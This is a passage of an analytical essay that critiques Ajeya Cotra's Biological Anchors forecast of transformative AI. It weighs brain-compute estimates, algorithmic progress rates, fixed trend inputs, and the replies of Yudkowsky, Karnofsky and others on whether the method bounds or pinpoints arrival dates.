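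The V100 comparison has a different problem because it depends on the brain figure it is supposed to adjust. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. A V100, at 10^14 FLOP/s and 300 watts, performs about 3 × 10^11, so it is about 150 times, or 2.2 orders of magnitude, less efficient. If the brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s instead, the gap shrinks to 1.2 orders. The gap would have been larger in 2000, when chips were less efficient, but the difference would have reflected progress in hardware rather than algorithms.

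Schneider-Joseph's point undermines only part of the training estimate. Cotra also compared a bee with AlphaStar, which used recent algorithms, and she took the number of training examples from existing systems. The neural-network anchors therefore contain some information about how well machines learned in 2020. The objection is strongest for the computation needed to run a model, because the kidney comparison contains no information about how good the algorithms were in any particular year, and widening the distribution by two orders of magnitude doesn't add any. Alexander, who had followed the debate since 2022, found the point new and asked whether everyone had missed it.

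### Trends entered as single numbers

Cotra used a probability distribution for the training requirement but single values for the trends that determine when a developer can meet it. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that this makes the model overconfident. Hobbhahn says the halving time for the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress should be distributions that change over time.

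One of Cotra's own sources, Christiano's reading of the 2013 study, put the halving time for algorithms anywhere from 13 to 36 months. In the simplified mixture of the six anchors, with algorithmic gains counted from 2020, a halving time of 13 months gives a date of about 2039, and 36 months gives about 2050. That 11-year difference is larger than the effect of a tenfold change in the brain figure, and it comes from a single input to which the model gave no spread.

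A distribution would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because the measured halving time, less than eight months, is well outside the range of 13 to 36 months. Spreading the probability evenly over that range would have produced a range of dates that better reflected the uncertainty, but it would still have missed the rate that followed. Hobbhahn's own version of the model, with a median of 2036, also used fixed rates, as he acknowledged.

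In Cotra's defence, she admitted that she had spent little time on algorithmic progress, and she gave readers a spreadsheet in which they could change her assumptions about it. Alexander used the spreadsheet for his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. He changed the weights on the anchors and cut the ceiling on spending from 1 percent of national output to 0.1 percent. He also assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in the price of computing, and faster algorithmic progress. The median forecast moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much.

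That test could not have revealed the problem, because the faster algorithms brought the date forward while the lower spending and slower price falls pushed it back, partly cancelling the effect. Varying one input at a time would have shown which inputs mattered. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the blogger nostalgebraist approved of Cotra's openness about where she had spent her time but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Of the three tests, her dates pass the one for disclosure but fail the one for coverage.

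It is less clear whether the ranges are also too narrow. Astral Codex Ten complains that Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as many people now expect. But nobody has built transformative AI, and experts surveyed in 2026 still gave a median of 2050 for a different milestone, so an 8 percent chance before 2030 could still prove reasonable. The measured growth rates show that one of her inputs was wrong by a large factor. That is a good reason to think she should have given early dates more probability, but it doesn't show that her forecast failed.

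### Does the model only extend a trend?

Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that Cotra's model, despite its elaborate structure, mostly assumes that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution.

By a rough calculation, Cotra's forecast depends much more on the falling price of computing than on the uncertainty in synapse counts. She puts 90 percent of the probability on the six anchors, whose combined distribution spans about 20 orders of magnitude. If that probability were spread evenly, each order would account for about 4.5 percentage points. She expects the price of computing to fall by about six orders before it levels off, which would supply about 27 of the 78 points she gives to transformative AI by 2100. The measured range for synapses is 0.7 orders of magnitude wide. Under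 her steeper scaling, it becomes about 1.3 orders of magnitude in the training requirement, or about six points.

Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as Cotra's assumption that no meteor would hit the Earth, and that her model is useful because it calculates a date given those assumptions. He is right that a model can depend on a trend and still be informative. But a meteor strike is very unlikely this century, while a change in the price trend for chips is quite possible, and Cotra herself expected one eventually. A forecaster can leave out the meteor without misleading anyone, but should give a range for the price trend because it is uncertain and supplies a third of the probability.

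### Whether the caveats help

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the brain's computation is the wrong starting point for forecasting AI, so wider ranges would not answer his objection. *Biological Anchors* quotes his comparison with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that advanced AI will arrive when technology can supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and computers use energy in very different ways, and Yudkowsky expects them to use computation just as differently. If he is right, even a perfect estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would be little help in predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

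He also argues that such a long, careful report, with its many alternative calculations, will probably make readers trust the method more. He thinks the authors should have thrown the method out and started again once they found that much uncertainty.

Nobody seems to have tested this claim about readers, but Alexander's review gives it some support. He notes that Open Philanthropy called Cotra's report informal, although it ran to 169 pages and was likely to influence millions of dollars in grants. His own summary also dropped some of Carlsmith's most important qualifications, even though he is a careful reader and was explaining the subject at length. However, a grant-maker that rejects a doubtful estimate must still base its decisions on some other guess, which may have no stated assumptions to criticize.

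Yudkowsky also suspected that the date came more from habit than from the calculation. He cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts advanced AI 30 years in the future. The median in Cotra's 2020 report was 2052, which was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett checked the rule by fitting a line to past forecasts. The line gave a wait of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. When he left out predictions later than 2100, the fit was better and the median forecast was 25 years away. The data are too scattered to show that anyone adjusted a model to reach a comfortable answer.

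Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that people can use the method without arriving at 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who interpreted the same report as pointing to 15 years or less. This fairly answers Platt's law. But if informed readers can get anything from 15 to 40 years out of one report, much of the final date depends on their own judgement, and the published percentages make the method look more precise than it is.

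### Bounds instead of dates

Karnofsky defends the method mainly by arguing that critics misunderstand its purpose. He agrees with most of their criticisms. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra describes, that computation probably isn't the only obstacle, and that the model leaves out factors that are sure to matter. He thinks the method is useful because it shows which dates would be surprising. He reasons that if developers can one day afford even an absurdly wasteful way of training such a system, they will probably have found a cheaper way by then.

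He turned this into probabilities, with a range of views that he could sympathize with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Views he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

The argument works for the two later dates. An upper bound on the computation required would make a long delay surprising once developers could meet it, but it doesn't make an early arrival surprising, since a method that needs less computation could appear at any time. Karnofsky's upper limit of 50 percent for 2036 therefore needs separate support. He argues that long tasks might take more computation than developers would have by then and that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and he saw no particular reason to expect a completely new approach in that time. These are reasonable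 judgements about AI research, but they draw little on neuroscience.

Cotra's report also presents its result as more than a bound. In a passage that *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes, she expects the model to overestimate the probability in the very short term, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and to underestimate it in the long term, when somebody will probably have found another path. She then recommends reading the probabilities as "a rough central estimate", so a reader who took 2052 as her best guess was following her advice. Karnofsky's interpretation is easier to defend but narrower than Cotra's.

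Yudkowsky rejected even the bound. He doubted that the method of 2020 could produce human-level intelligence at any scale, and suspected that a GPT-style model scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Later models have far surpassed that level, and public ones now complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so his prediction looks wrong. But developers have also changed how they train the models, and nobody has trained one with the 3 × 10^14 parameters that Cotra had in mind.

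For the bounding argument, underestimating the brain's computation matters more than overestimating it. An overestimate only makes the bound looser than necessary, but an underestimate makes it too early, and Carlsmith's choice of experts may have biased him toward underestimating. An error within his range would do little harm. In the simplified mixture, even a brain figure of 10^17 FLOP/s gives a median date of 2062, close to Karnofsky's even odds by 2060. The dendrite-based estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s raises the training requirement above the evolution anchor and would invalidate the bound.
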